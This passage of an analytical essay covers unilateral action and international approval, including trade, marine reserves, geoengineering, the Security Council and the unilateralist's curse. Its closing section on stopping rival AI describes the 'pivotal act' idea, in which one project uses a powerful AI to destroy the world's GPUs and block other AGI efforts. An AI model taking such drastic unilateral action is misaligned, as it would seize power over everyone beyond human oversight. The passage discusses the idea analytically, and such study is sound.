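In May 1998 a WTO panel ruled against the ban, reasoning that measures of this type would threaten the whole trading system. The Appellate Body rejected that reasoning on appeal in October. According to *The WTO Appellate Body In Shrimp/Turtle*, an article in a European law review, it held that a unilateral measure isn't excluded from Article XX merely because of its design. It also accepted that turtles were an exhaustible resource and that the ban served to conserve them. A WTO booklet quotes it as saying that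 member states "can and should" protect endangered species. The United States still lost because of how it had applied the ban.

| What the Appellate Body faulted in 1998 | What the United States then changed | What it still decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| It demanded essentially the same programme as its own | It accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness | Which programmes were comparable |
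| It refused shrimp caught with the devices if the country had no certificate | It admitted such shipments | What proof a shipment needed |
| It negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants | It opened talks with states around the Indian Ocean and offered training | Whether to keep the ban during the talks |
| It gave applicants no hearing, written reasons or appeal | It gave notice, reasons and a chance to respond | The final decision |

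The United States had also given Caribbean countries three years to adapt, while the Asian exporters had about four months.

Malaysia was not satisfied with the changes and argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement on turtles before it could ban other countries' shrimp. The Appellate Body disagreed in its report (circulated on 22 October 2001, according to the WTO's summary of the case). If a finished agreement were required, any country in the negotiations could block the measure by refusing to sign. The ban could therefore stand as long as the United States kept making serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement.

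The law professor Robert Howse describes the conditions in the chapeau as a way of policing unilateralism. They allow judges to look for a gap between what a measure does and what its stated purpose requires. The gap was clearest when the United States refused shrimp that fishermen had caught with the devices, because keeping out that shrimp saved no turtles directly. Environmentalists replied that if the United States accepts single shipments, an exporter can send it shrimp from the few boats that use the devices and sell the rest elsewhere, so only pressure on the whole country protects the turtles. Their argument may be right, but a government that wanted leverage over other countries could also use it.

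In 1998 the Appellate Body had already found discrimination, so it did not decide whether the ban was a disguised trade restriction, the charge closest to one of bad motive. Its rulings also did not remove the imbalance of power. Any member may in principle restrict imports to protect turtles, but a threat to do so is much more powerful from the United States than from Malaysia.

### The Chagos reserve

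Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. By 1973 it had removed the islanders to make way for an American military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. On 1 April 2010 the British government declared a marine protected area larger than France around the archipelago and banned commercial fishing there. Many conservationists were delighted, because the reefs are among the healthiest in the world. The ban did not cover the waters around Diego Garcia, where people from the base kept fishing.

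That December, newspapers published a cable, obtained by WikiLeaks, that the American embassy in London had sent in May 2009. The embassy reported that a British official had said a marine park would in effect end the former residents' claims to resettle the islands. It commented that a reserve might indeed be the most effective long-term way to keep them out.

A private remark is usually better evidence of motive than a public announcement, because the speaker does not expect the people it concerns to hear it. But this official was talking to Americans who wanted to know whether the reserve would interfere with their base, so he had a reason to stress its usefulness to them even if his government mainly wanted to protect coral. He was also not the minister who made the decision. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a lower court should have admitted the cable as evidence, but the majority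 thought it would have made no difference to the outcome, and the islanders' claim that the government had acted for an improper purpose failed.

Mauritius took Britain to arbitration under the Law of the Sea Convention. In March 2015 all five arbitrators found that Britain had broken the Convention by declaring the reserve without proper consultation. In 1965 Britain had promised Mauritius fishing rights around the islands, and the return of the islands once it no longer needed them for defence. The tribunal held that these promises were binding and that Britain had not taken enough account of them. It took no view on whether the reserve was good for the environment.

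The arbitrators disagreed about how much more to decide. The majority were Ivan Shearer, Christopher Greenwood and Albert Hoffmann, according to *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration*, a journal article on the award. They declined to decide whether Britain was entitled to act as the islands' coastal state, and made no finding of an ulterior motive. James Kateka and Rüdiger Wolfrum dissented in part. According to a summary from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, they thought that separating the islands from Mauritius in 1965 had violated the principles of decolonisation and self-determination. They also wrote that Britain had put British and American defence interests above Mauritius's rights both in 1965 and when it created the reserve.

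The majority's approach is easier to apply because outsiders can check whether a government consulted its neighbours but can rarely prove why it acted. However, a government with a hidden purpose can pass this test by consulting carefully and then doing what it always intended. The dissenters' approach would catch that government, but it might also condemn a useful reserve because of who created it. US-Asia Law Institute's *Mauritius v United Kingdom* also cites a case from four years later, in which the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. On that view, Britain had no right to create the reserve, whatever its purpose.

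### Iron, balloons and a cancelled flight

A fishing ban affects the people who fish in one place, but altering the ocean or the atmosphere may affect people everywhere, most of whom have no court where they can complain. Private groups have already tried this on a small scale, and the amount of material they released does not reliably predict how strongly others objected.

| Project | What it released | Who objected | Main objections |
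|---|---|---|---|
| Haida Gwaii, 2012 | About 100 tonnes of iron sulphate | Scientists, campaigners, the Council of the Haida Nation, parties to the ocean-dumping treaties | Harm, secrecy and profit |
| Make Sunsets, since 2022 | About 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide, by its own 2025 count | Mexico, most researchers, environmentalists | Lack of consent, sale of credits |
| SCoPEx test flight, 2021 | Nothing | The Saami Council, Swedish environmental groups | Lack of consent, and what the research might lead to |
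| Stardust, since 2023 | Unclear | Researchers, campaigners, governance experts | Secrecy, profit and lack of public authority |

In July 2012 a company owned by the Haida village of Old Massett spread iron in the Pacific, west of the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii. Iron feeds plankton, and the company hoped the plankton would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, which would allow it to sell carbon credits. The villagers had voted to fund the project, so it had more local consent than most. The public learned of it only in October, from a British newspaper, although the company's president said several Canadian agencies had known. The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents the wider community, said nobody could predict the consequences of interfering with nature on such a scale.

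Scientists objected that the company could not tell whether the iron had done any good, and that artificial blooms can damage ocean life. The countries in the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, expressed grave concern. The vote in Old Massett did not satisfy them, because the village had no right to experiment on the ocean beyond the islands. In 2013 parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment to regulate such projects, but it had not come into force more than a decade later.

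Solar geoengineering is the attempt to cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, attempts this by releasing balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective droplets. A founder of the company launched the first two balloons from the Mexican state of Baja California in 2022 without asking anyone. In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It complained that the company had acted without notice and without the consent of the government or nearby communities.

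These releases were far too small to affect the climate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that the company disclosed a total of about 0.1 tons after the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which temporarily cooled the world, released about 15 million tons, or 150 million times as much. The company also seems unlikely to have been seeking dominance, since it had only 13 months of cash left in December, according to Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026). Mexico's objection still holds, because it concerned the company's right to start and would apply equally to a larger, better-funded successor. Many researchers had a more self-interested objection. According to the Academy, they complained that the balloons discredited more responsible work.

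Harvard's solar geoengineering project, SCoPEx, planned to release a small quantity of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. Experiments on this scale may use about a kilogram of aerosols, far less than a plane flight emits, according to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* in Physics Today. The team planned a flight over northern Sweden in June 2021 to test only the balloon's equipment, without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Sámi people in four countries, wrote with Swedish environmental groups to object that nobody had consulted them. They also feared that research would make geoengineering more likely and weaken efforts to cut emissions. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight in March 2021, and Harvard dropped the project in 2024.

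SCoPEx had an advisory committee and published its plans, which gave opponents the information and time to object. Make Sunsets asked no one for permission and continued launching balloons until at least February 2026. If projects that seek consent tend to stop while others continue, the remaining projects will be run by people who care less about consent, and the public will have more reason to distrust them. In 2024, the American Geophysical Union proposed ethical principles meant to build public trust. *American Geophysical Union Proposes Ethics for Geoengineering* (Zhang, 2024) notes that local opposition had by then blocked several experiments.

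### Stardust

The best-funded company in the field is Stardust Solutions, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that it has raised $75 million, hired a Washington lobbying firm and wants governments as customers. Two of the founders had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government, but the company says it is not affiliated with that government. It argues that humanity may need an emergency brake if cuts in emissions fail. A Stardust paper by Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) goes further and suggests that reflecting sunlight may be the only way to limit warming in the coming decades, a conclusion in which the company has a financial interest.

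In 2023 Stardust offered investors a plan for full global deployment as soon as 2035, with revenues of around $1.5 billion a year. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company now calls this plan outdated. Stardust also required scientists to sign nondisclosure agreements before studying its technology. In *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026), the company's leaders say they would allow the technology to be used only if a national government judged it safe and necessary.

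Stardust became more open during 2026. In April it published guiding principles and proposed safety requirements, and invited the public to hold it to them. In May it released six papers and revealed that its particles are made of amorphous silica, with a calcium carbonate core in one version. SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering, asked specialists for their reactions both times. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit on the governance of the field, said that the principles were broad and that nobody independent could verify them. Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official who had advised the company, wanted to see how it put each principle into practice. Both were asking for evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company could have written the same principles.

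The disclosure in May was somewhat better evidence, because Stardust exposed its work to criticism and received plenty. SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* collects the responses:

- On harm, the climate scientist David Keith said that the new particles carried more unknown risks than sulphates, which researchers have studied for decades. Ali Akherati of the research group Reflective pointed out that the chemistry tests took place at room temperature, far from the conditions in the stratosphere.
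- On secrecy, Sandro Vattioni of ETH Zurich said that no company with competing interests should lead such research, especially one that withheld key findings for so long.
- On profit, Daniele Visioni of Cornell University attributed the company's overconfidence to its need to justify the money it had taken from investors.
- On consent, the campaigner Quentin Scott said that no nation has the authority to alter global sunlight unilaterally, and that companies certainly do not.

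Two respondents, Yvette Ramos and Filipe Duarte Santos of the University of Lisbon, were more favourable. They found the company unusually transparent and thought patents were secondary to its plans. Hiar, however, describes patents as a key part of the company's business strategy. If Hiar is right, the timing of the disclosure matters, because a company that has already applied for a patent can describe its invention without losing the right to own it. It therefore risks less by publishing than an outsider might suppose.

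Stardust's plans at the end of 2026 remain conditional. In October its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, put the price at $10 billion a year for each million tons of particles, according to the Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026). He said each million tons would cool the Earth by half a degree Celsius (0.9 degrees Fahrenheit). *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, which Talati runs, accuses the company of outdoor activity without public consultation. SRM360's *Stardust* also says the company appears to have run some outdoor experiments at undisclosed places and dates. The German broadcaster DW reports that Yedvab has said no outdoor testing will take place for now.

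On 3 December, Kushnir, two Stardust colleagues and the law professor Matthew Waxman argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Better measurement would help governments whether or not they used the technology, and it would also create a use for the kind of product Stardust makes.

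Stardust could answer most of its critics by letting independent laboratories test its particles, publishing everything and giving up its patents. Scott's objection would remain, because even a perfectly safe particle released by a charity would change the sunlight of people who had not agreed to it. Stardust's promise to wait for a government only partly meets this objection, since one government cannot consent for the others. Pasztor told Politico, in *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun*, that he worried about a billionaire with close ties to a government, most likely the American one, who might try solar geoengineering without consulting the rest of the world.

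### The free driver

The economist Martin Weitzman described the general form of this worry in a 2015 paper on what he called free-driver externalities. The world cuts emissions too little because free riders leave the expense to others. Solar geoengineering may be so cheap that a single country could pay for it, and the country that wants the most cooling would then decide for everyone. A similar problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises when actors who share a goal differ in how well they expect a risky measure to turn out.

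In an invented example, five countries want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. Each loses 1 point for every degree below the level it wants and 3 points for every degree above it. If the country that wants 1.5 degrees acts alone, it chooses that level, and the other four lose a total of 14.4 points. Under a complete ban, all five together lose only 2.7 points. The best level is 0.2 degrees, at which they lose 2.5.

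Weitzman's remedy is for countries to vote on the level of cooling under a supermajority rule. If *a* is the loss from a degree too little and *b* the loss from a degree too much, more cooling reduces the total loss only while the share of countries that want more exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is three quarters in the example. Four countries out of five would vote to go from 0 to 0.2 degrees, but only three would vote to go further, so cooling stops at 0.2 degrees, where the total loss is smallest. The rule relies on every country suffering equally from a given error, which is doubtful, and on the most eager country accepting the result when it loses the vote.

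Joshua Horton's "Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism" (2011) argues that fears of a lone state taking control of the climate rest more on assumption than on analysis of the situation states would face. A state cannot secure the climate it wants if others release their own particles, counteract its efforts or otherwise retaliate, so it has strong reasons to seek their cooperation before it begins.

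The same example can test his argument. If the temperature change goes from 0.2 to 1.5 degrees, the eager country gains 1.3 points and the other four lose 13.2. Any threatened punishment worth more than 1.3 points should deter it, and the others have enough at stake to inflict a good deal more. But each of the four would rather another did the punishing, so the free-riding problem returns. A threat that would stop a small country might also have little effect on a great power.

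Recent evidence supports Horton about small actors. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China could stop somebody else from doing it if they wanted to, but she did not say who could stop either of them. Many governments already spend more than $10 billion a year on their armed forces, so Yedvab's price would not deter a large state. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage.

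A state that began cooling the planet with stratospheric particles for good motives could still gain lasting power over others. The particles fall out and need constant replacement, while the carbon dioxide stays. If the operator stopped suddenly after several decades, the suppressed warming would return within years, an effect known as termination shock. Other countries would therefore depend on the operator to continue, and it could demand something in return. They also could not easily tell whether it was harming them. According to Lazard's collection, climate models disagree about whether some regions would become wetter or drier, and the weather varies a good deal naturally. A country whose monsoon failed might blame the operator, and neither side could prove its case.

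More than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes them as still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Governments at the UN Environment Assembly have considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither, so a state that wanted the world's consent before starting would have no agreed procedure for getting it.

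## Why approval by others changes the judgement

A state that plans to bomb a reactor or cool the planet has two reasons to seek approval from others, even if it is sure of its own good intentions. First, it may be wrong about whether the measure will help, and others who judge the question separately may catch the mistake. This reason would hold even if everyone trusted the state completely. Second, it has to convince audiences who can check neither its intentions nor the intelligence it relies on. They can learn something from whether others who were free to refuse gave their consent.

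### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of twenty nations that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone. The most optimistic nation has then decided for the rest, and the most optimistic judge in a large group is probably too optimistic.

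Suppose that a measure would do harm, that any of ten actors could take it alone, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. For N actors who each err with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With the same 10% error rate, that is 19% for two actors and 88% for twenty.

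The same thing happens at auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that a winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor estimates the measure's value with a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the measure good. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about even. The worse a measure is, the less likely actors are to mistake it for a good one, so the unilateralist's curse is strongest for measures that are only somewhat harmful.

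Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that involves a preventive motive. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's bomb project. That overstates his role, because a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to start it, but his reasoning shows how a well-meaning person can act on a mistaken forecast.

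Their remedy is a "principle of conformity". People acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this in several ways:

- They can share their evidence and reasoning. This takes time, it may be dangerous if the information is itself the hazard, and they may still disagree afterwards.
- An actor who cannot consult the others can ask what the measure is probably worth, given that everyone else has declined to take it. In one version of the model, an actor who has one counterpart should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and an actor who has three should wait for an estimate above 1.
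- They can obey a group decision even if they still think it wrong. The group might follow an existing law, hold a majority vote, or, if nobody can communicate, try to guess how a vote would go.

The next table shows several rules applied to the ten actors, assuming each actor also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good measure harmful.

| Rule | Harmful measure goes ahead | Good measure is blocked |
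|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten may act | 65% | Almost never |
| One member, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 10% |
| Six of the ten must agree | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | Almost never | 65% |

Requiring unanimity reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this unilateral spoiling and think some UN Security Council vetoes are examples.

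Majority voting is less reliable in practice than in the table, because governments' mistakes are rarely independent. If all ten rely on one ally's intelligence and believe whatever it reports, a vote among them is no safer than a decision by one. Approval is more reliable when those who give it have examined the evidence themselves.

It is also unclear who should vote. If only nations able to carry out a measure can vote, three nations could decide for millions of people elsewhere, nearly all of whom oppose it. This rule would also exclude any nation that chose not to develop the ability because it thought the measure was a bad idea. But a nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote that binds the others.

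### Whether deference blocks good acts

One objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, though most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and accept that it is not at all clear that their principle would have had good results in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, treats this as a concession that history does not support them.

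"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that lone actors may seem to have a good record because people remember those who succeeded and forget those who failed. It also suggests that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse was a useful counterweight. That last point would not apply to a field that rewards people for acting first.

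These replies work better for bombing a reactor than for publishing a document. Ellsberg revealed information that others could then judge for themselves, while a state that bombs a reactor imposes its decision on people who may never see the evidence. However, the model gives every actor the same chance of error, and sometimes one government knows more than the rest. If it defers to them, its knowledge goes unused. But governments nearly always think they know more, and those that are wrong feel as sure as those that are right.

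### What consent shows about motive

Powerful states often ask an international organisation to approve a war that they could fight without its help. *Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson 2006) argues that they do so to make using force less politically damaging. By asking, a state accepts limits on its aims and methods, spends effort on bargaining, loses time, and faces closer scrutiny afterwards. A state with larger ambitions than it admits should be less willing to accept these burdens, so foreign leaders can take a request for approval as a sign of limited aims.

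His main case is the Gulf War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Arab leaders suspected that the United States wanted to dominate the region. A Soviet official complained that nothing guaranteed the Americans would leave Saudi Arabia after the crisis. By November every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Security Council approval a condition of supporting an attack.

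The Americans accepted delay and compromise to get that approval. They and the British had ships ready to enforce the trade embargo on Iraq, but let vessels through for nearly three weeks while the Soviet Union delayed a resolution allowing force. Margaret Thatcher warned that going back to the Council would limit their freedom to act. In November the Soviet Union asked for Iraq to have until 31 January to withdraw, but the Americans wanted an earlier date. The Council settled on 15 January, a French compromise. Almost forty countries sent personnel, and foreign governments contributed $54 billion.

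The coalition stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait, although polls before the war had shown that many Americans wanted Saddam Hussein removed. President George H. W. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond the Council's resolutions. Thompson acknowledges that the likely cost of an occupation and the fear of a power vacuum also mattered, so the resolutions do not fully explain why the coalition stopped.

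Some of the delay also sacrificed little, since the Americans needed time to move troops and equipment. Thompson thinks they waited several weeks longer than this required. Observers would also need to know what Bush would have done if approval had been refused. A government that plans to attack whatever the answer loses little more than time by asking, so it deserves less credit for asking than one that would accept a refusal.

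In his account, most people in other countries have neither the time nor the means to study a distant crisis, so they look for a source without an obvious stake in it. In January 2003 two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN rather than George W. Bush's administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

How much people can learn from approval depends on who gives it. In *Securing Approval* (2011), the political scientist Terrence Chapman argues that support is more informative from a body that is hard to persuade, and opposition more informative from one that is usually friendly. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose an onlooker starts out 50% confident that a state's motive is protective, and the state asks either its close allies or a council of states with mixed interests for approval.

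| Who decides | Chance of approval if protective | Chance of approval if dominating | Belief after approval | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Mixed council | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

Approval from a state's allies barely changes an onlooker's judgement of its motive, because the allies would probably have supported a bid for dominance too. The allies' refusal weakens the state's claim to be acting protectively more than the council's refusal does. If a rival would veto anything the state proposed, its veto is not evidence about the state's motive.

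The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, a small group of neighbouring islands, backed the American invasion of Grenada in 1983, but the UN General Assembly deplored it by 108 votes to 9. The islands had more to fear from Grenada's new rulers than most of the Assembly did, so their support may have been sincere, but onlookers elsewhere had little reason to treat it as a neutral judgement.

### The Council as a political pact

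Erik Voeten thinks this kind of theory gives the Security Council too much credit as a judge. In "The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of ..." (2005), he points out that its members bargain in private, apply no consistent legal standard and don't represent the world very well. Yet governments care a great deal about its approval. He explains this by calling the Council an elite pact, an agreement among leading states about how far a superpower may go. A state that uses force with the Council's approval stays within the pact, while one that acts without it gives the others a shared signal to resist, which none of them could easily organise alone.

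The two theories differ on bought votes. Secretary of State James Baker spent much of November 1990 offering concessions and side-payments in return for support for the resolution authorising force. Yemen voted against it, and the United States cut aid to Yemen. If approval is treated as evidence of a good cause, each bought vote weakens that evidence. In a pact, however, payments are an ordinary part of reaching agreement, and a state that has to pay for consent is still under some restraint.

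Voeten's theory seems to better explain why governments accept such an untidy procedure. It also makes approval weaker evidence of a protective motive, since the leading states could agree to let one of them dominate a region if it compensated them enough. Thompson better explains why Arab governments worried less about American aims once the Council had set limits. The theories are partly compatible, because a state that accepts a pact also shows that it can abide by one. But approval is then evidence of how far the state means to go, and little evidence of whether the danger is real.

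### What polls and experiments have found

Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, studied the jump in a president's popularity that often follows an international crisis. They compared these jumps across all of America's militarised disputes with other states from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for other influences, they found that Security Council support increased the jump by as many as nine points of presidential approval.

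Researchers cannot fully separate the effect of approval from the reasons it was given in historical cases, because the Council is more likely to support a war against an obvious aggressor, and such a war might be popular without its approval. Thompson doubts that approval has a reliable effect at home, since Americans often rally behind a president who acts alone and looks tough.

Experiments avoid the problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in East Timor and varied whether international institutions endorsed it. An endorsement raised support among people who valued the institution's opinion or had little confidence in the president. For them, it served as a second opinion on the intervention.

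In a later experiment, Grieco, Matsumura and Tago (*Unpacking the Cues*) presented Americans with a Trump administration proposal for a safe zone in Syria. They tested UN and NATO backing separately and took account of how much confidence each respondent had in Trump. That confidence again appeared to affect how people responded to the backing.

If this pattern is general, approval by others has an advantage over the signals that an actor sends by itself. In the experiments on Iran, reassurance mostly persuaded the people who needed it least, while a second opinion seems to persuade some of those who distrust the speaker. The comparison is loose, however, because doubting one's own president is different from doubting a foreign enemy.

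Ordinary polls give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In 2012 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 51% of Americans opposed a UN-authorised strike on Iran's nuclear facilities, while 70% opposed an American strike without UN authorisation. Seeking approval and being refused may also win more support than never seeking it. In a Gallup poll taken days before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 54% of Americans favoured invading if the UN Security Council rejected a resolution, compared with 47% if their government never sought a vote.

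These studies mostly measure whether people support a war, which is a poor guide to what they think of its motive. Approval may reassure people about the motive, but it may also lead them to expect that allies will share the burden or that the war will succeed. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking respondents why they think the president is acting. It would also need to include people in the countries that feel threatened, since Americans judging their own government are rarely the hardest people to convince that its intent is protective.

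### Answering for the case before and after

A council can still approve a war on the basis of a false case. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose to make states answer for what they say, both when they ask for permission and when the results are known. Their scheme has five steps:

1. A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of other states. It agrees in advance that an impartial body will review its actions.
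2. It takes its evidence to the Security Council, which considers the alternatives as well.
3. The Council votes. If it blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own rules of accountability.
4. Afterwards, the impartial body examines whether the state's claims were accurate and its force proportionate. It also examines the claims of the governments that opposed the action.
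5. If the findings go against the attacker, it faces sanctions. If they go against its opponents, the opponents face them instead.

In the scheme Banta (2018) describes in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, the danger has to involve a planned wrong that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights, so fear of a shift in power isn't enough. If the review vindicates the attacker, states that did not share the burden could have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace.

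The last two steps make dishonesty riskier, but the size of the penalty matters. Suppose that a successful war is worth 10 to any state that starts one, and that reviewers find against 60% of dishonest attackers and 20% of honest ones, whose intelligence was wrong. A penalty above 16.7 deters dishonest states, because 60% of it is more than 10, but a penalty above 50 would also deter honest ones. Reviewers could widen the range that deters only dishonest states by asking whether a state's claims matched the evidence it had at the time, because they would then find against fewer honest states.

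Penalties for opponents need the same care. A government that votes against a war because the evidence is thin has judged well, even if the danger later proves real. If it risks paying for reconstruction every time it votes no, it may start approving wars it doubts.

The review is also much easier after an occupation than after an air strike. American inspectors could search Iraq in 2003, while Syria cleared the ruins of its reactor before anyone could examine them.

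Lee (2005), in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, makes a moral objection that better procedures cannot resolve. He argues that the scheme doesn't show why a state should become liable to attack for aggression it is only expected to commit. Even if many governments agree with the forecast, the target still hasn't attacked anyone. Allen Buchanan's answer, as Banta summarises it, is that the target may already be wrongfully imposing a dire risk on others. That answer is convincing when the target has made plans to attack, but much less convincing when it has only acquired the means.

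Banta himself objects that the scheme neglects what happens after the war. People in the defeated country did not vote, and they have no reason to believe an invader's assurances to the rest of the world. He imagines the Iraq war with these procedures in place and concludes that they would probably not have reduced the harm afterwards enough to justify the war. Approval may therefore change how other states view a war while leaving the target's population as hostile as before.

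### Vetoes, control and delay

Vetoes would block good measures even if nobody cast them selfishly. If each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members honestly misjudged a good measure 10% of the time, at least one would veto it 41% of the time. These members also use vetoes to protect themselves and their allies.

The proposed coalition of democracies is meant to solve this problem. Its critics, whom Banta reviews, object that it would give some countries special rights to govern others, and that a general permission for preventive war would lead to too many wars. By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had also become sceptical of such a coalition, partly because Russia and China would see it as a hostile alliance. They suggested instead that a fragile democracy could authorise chosen states in advance to intervene if its government was violently overthrown. This arrangement respects the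 country's consent, but no government would agree in advance to a strike on its own weapons programme.

Other bodies can already express a judgement when the Security Council is deadlocked. Since 1950 the General Assembly has claimed the power to recommend collective action, including force, after a veto, and since 2022 it has also met to debate each veto. A reply to the 2011 proposal in Ethics & International Affairs (2011) points out that the UN Charter provides for regional security organisations, some of which have acted without the Council's explicit approval. Wider support of this kind lets onlookers distinguish an action that one rival blocked from one that almost everyone opposed, though it doesn't make a strike legal.

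Powerful states can also influence the states that judge them. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in "How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" (2006) that American aid to a country rises by 59% on average when that country takes one of the Council's rotating seats, and that it rises most in years when the Council has important business. According to Banta, Buchanan thinks powerful states would still accept real constraints because they need credibility and allies. That is plausible mainly for states that need their neighbours' bases or money.

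One way to judge a body's approval is to check whether it has ever refused the state asking for it. The Security Council would not back the United States over Iraq in 2003, which gives its earlier approvals more weight. If a body has always agreed with its most powerful member, or depends on that member for money, its approval adds little to the member's own claim.

Delay is harder to deal with in a preventive case than in the Gulf War, where the aggression had already happened openly. A state that announces its plan to bomb a laboratory gives the target time to move the equipment, and may also have to reveal the spy who told it about the laboratory. The fifteen governments on the UN Security Council are unlikely to keep a planned air raid secret for long. A small panel, however, could examine the evidence in secret, much as outside evaluators now examine unreleased models at some AI companies.

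A state could instead act first in an emergency and submit to review afterwards. Under American surveillance law, for example, the attorney general may approve emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply for one within seven days. If the judge refuses, the government generally cannot use what it collected, so officials have a reason to use the procedure only when they expect a judge to approve. The UN Charter also lets a state defend itself before the Security Council has met, but requires it to report at once.

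The main difference is reversibility, since a judge can order officials to stop listening but nobody can restore a bombed reactor or the people who died in it. Any state that expects to lose a vote will also be tempted to use the exception. The exception would be harder to abuse if a state could use it only when waiting would destroy the chance to act, had to give reviewers its evidence within days, and had to accept the penalties before it knew what the reviewers would find.

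NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 came close to this pattern. NATO acted without the UN Security Council's authorisation because Russia would have vetoed it. Two days into the bombing, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian-backed demand that it stop. An independent commission, proposed by Sweden's prime minister, concluded the following year that the campaign had been illegal but legitimate. NATO had not agreed beforehand to accept the commission's findings, and the commission could not have penalised NATO for making a false case for the bombing.

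## Attempts to stop or slow a rival's AI

No body like the Security Council is responsible for approving measures against dangerous AI. Researchers and governments that fear other people's AI have therefore made their own plans to stop or slow it, from a secret project inside one laboratory to missile strikes on data centres. Most of these plans would leave the actor that carries them out ahead of the rivals it stops.

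### Pivotal acts

The most extreme private plan is a pivotal act, in which one project uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case for it in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds tiny machines to destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models. He says he doesn't advocate destroying GPUs and uses the example only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

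His argument depends on how fast the ability to build a world-destroying AI spreads. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he expects that two years after one group can build such an AI, five more will be able to. If each of the five has, say, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. The leading group can't lower that figure by being careful itself.

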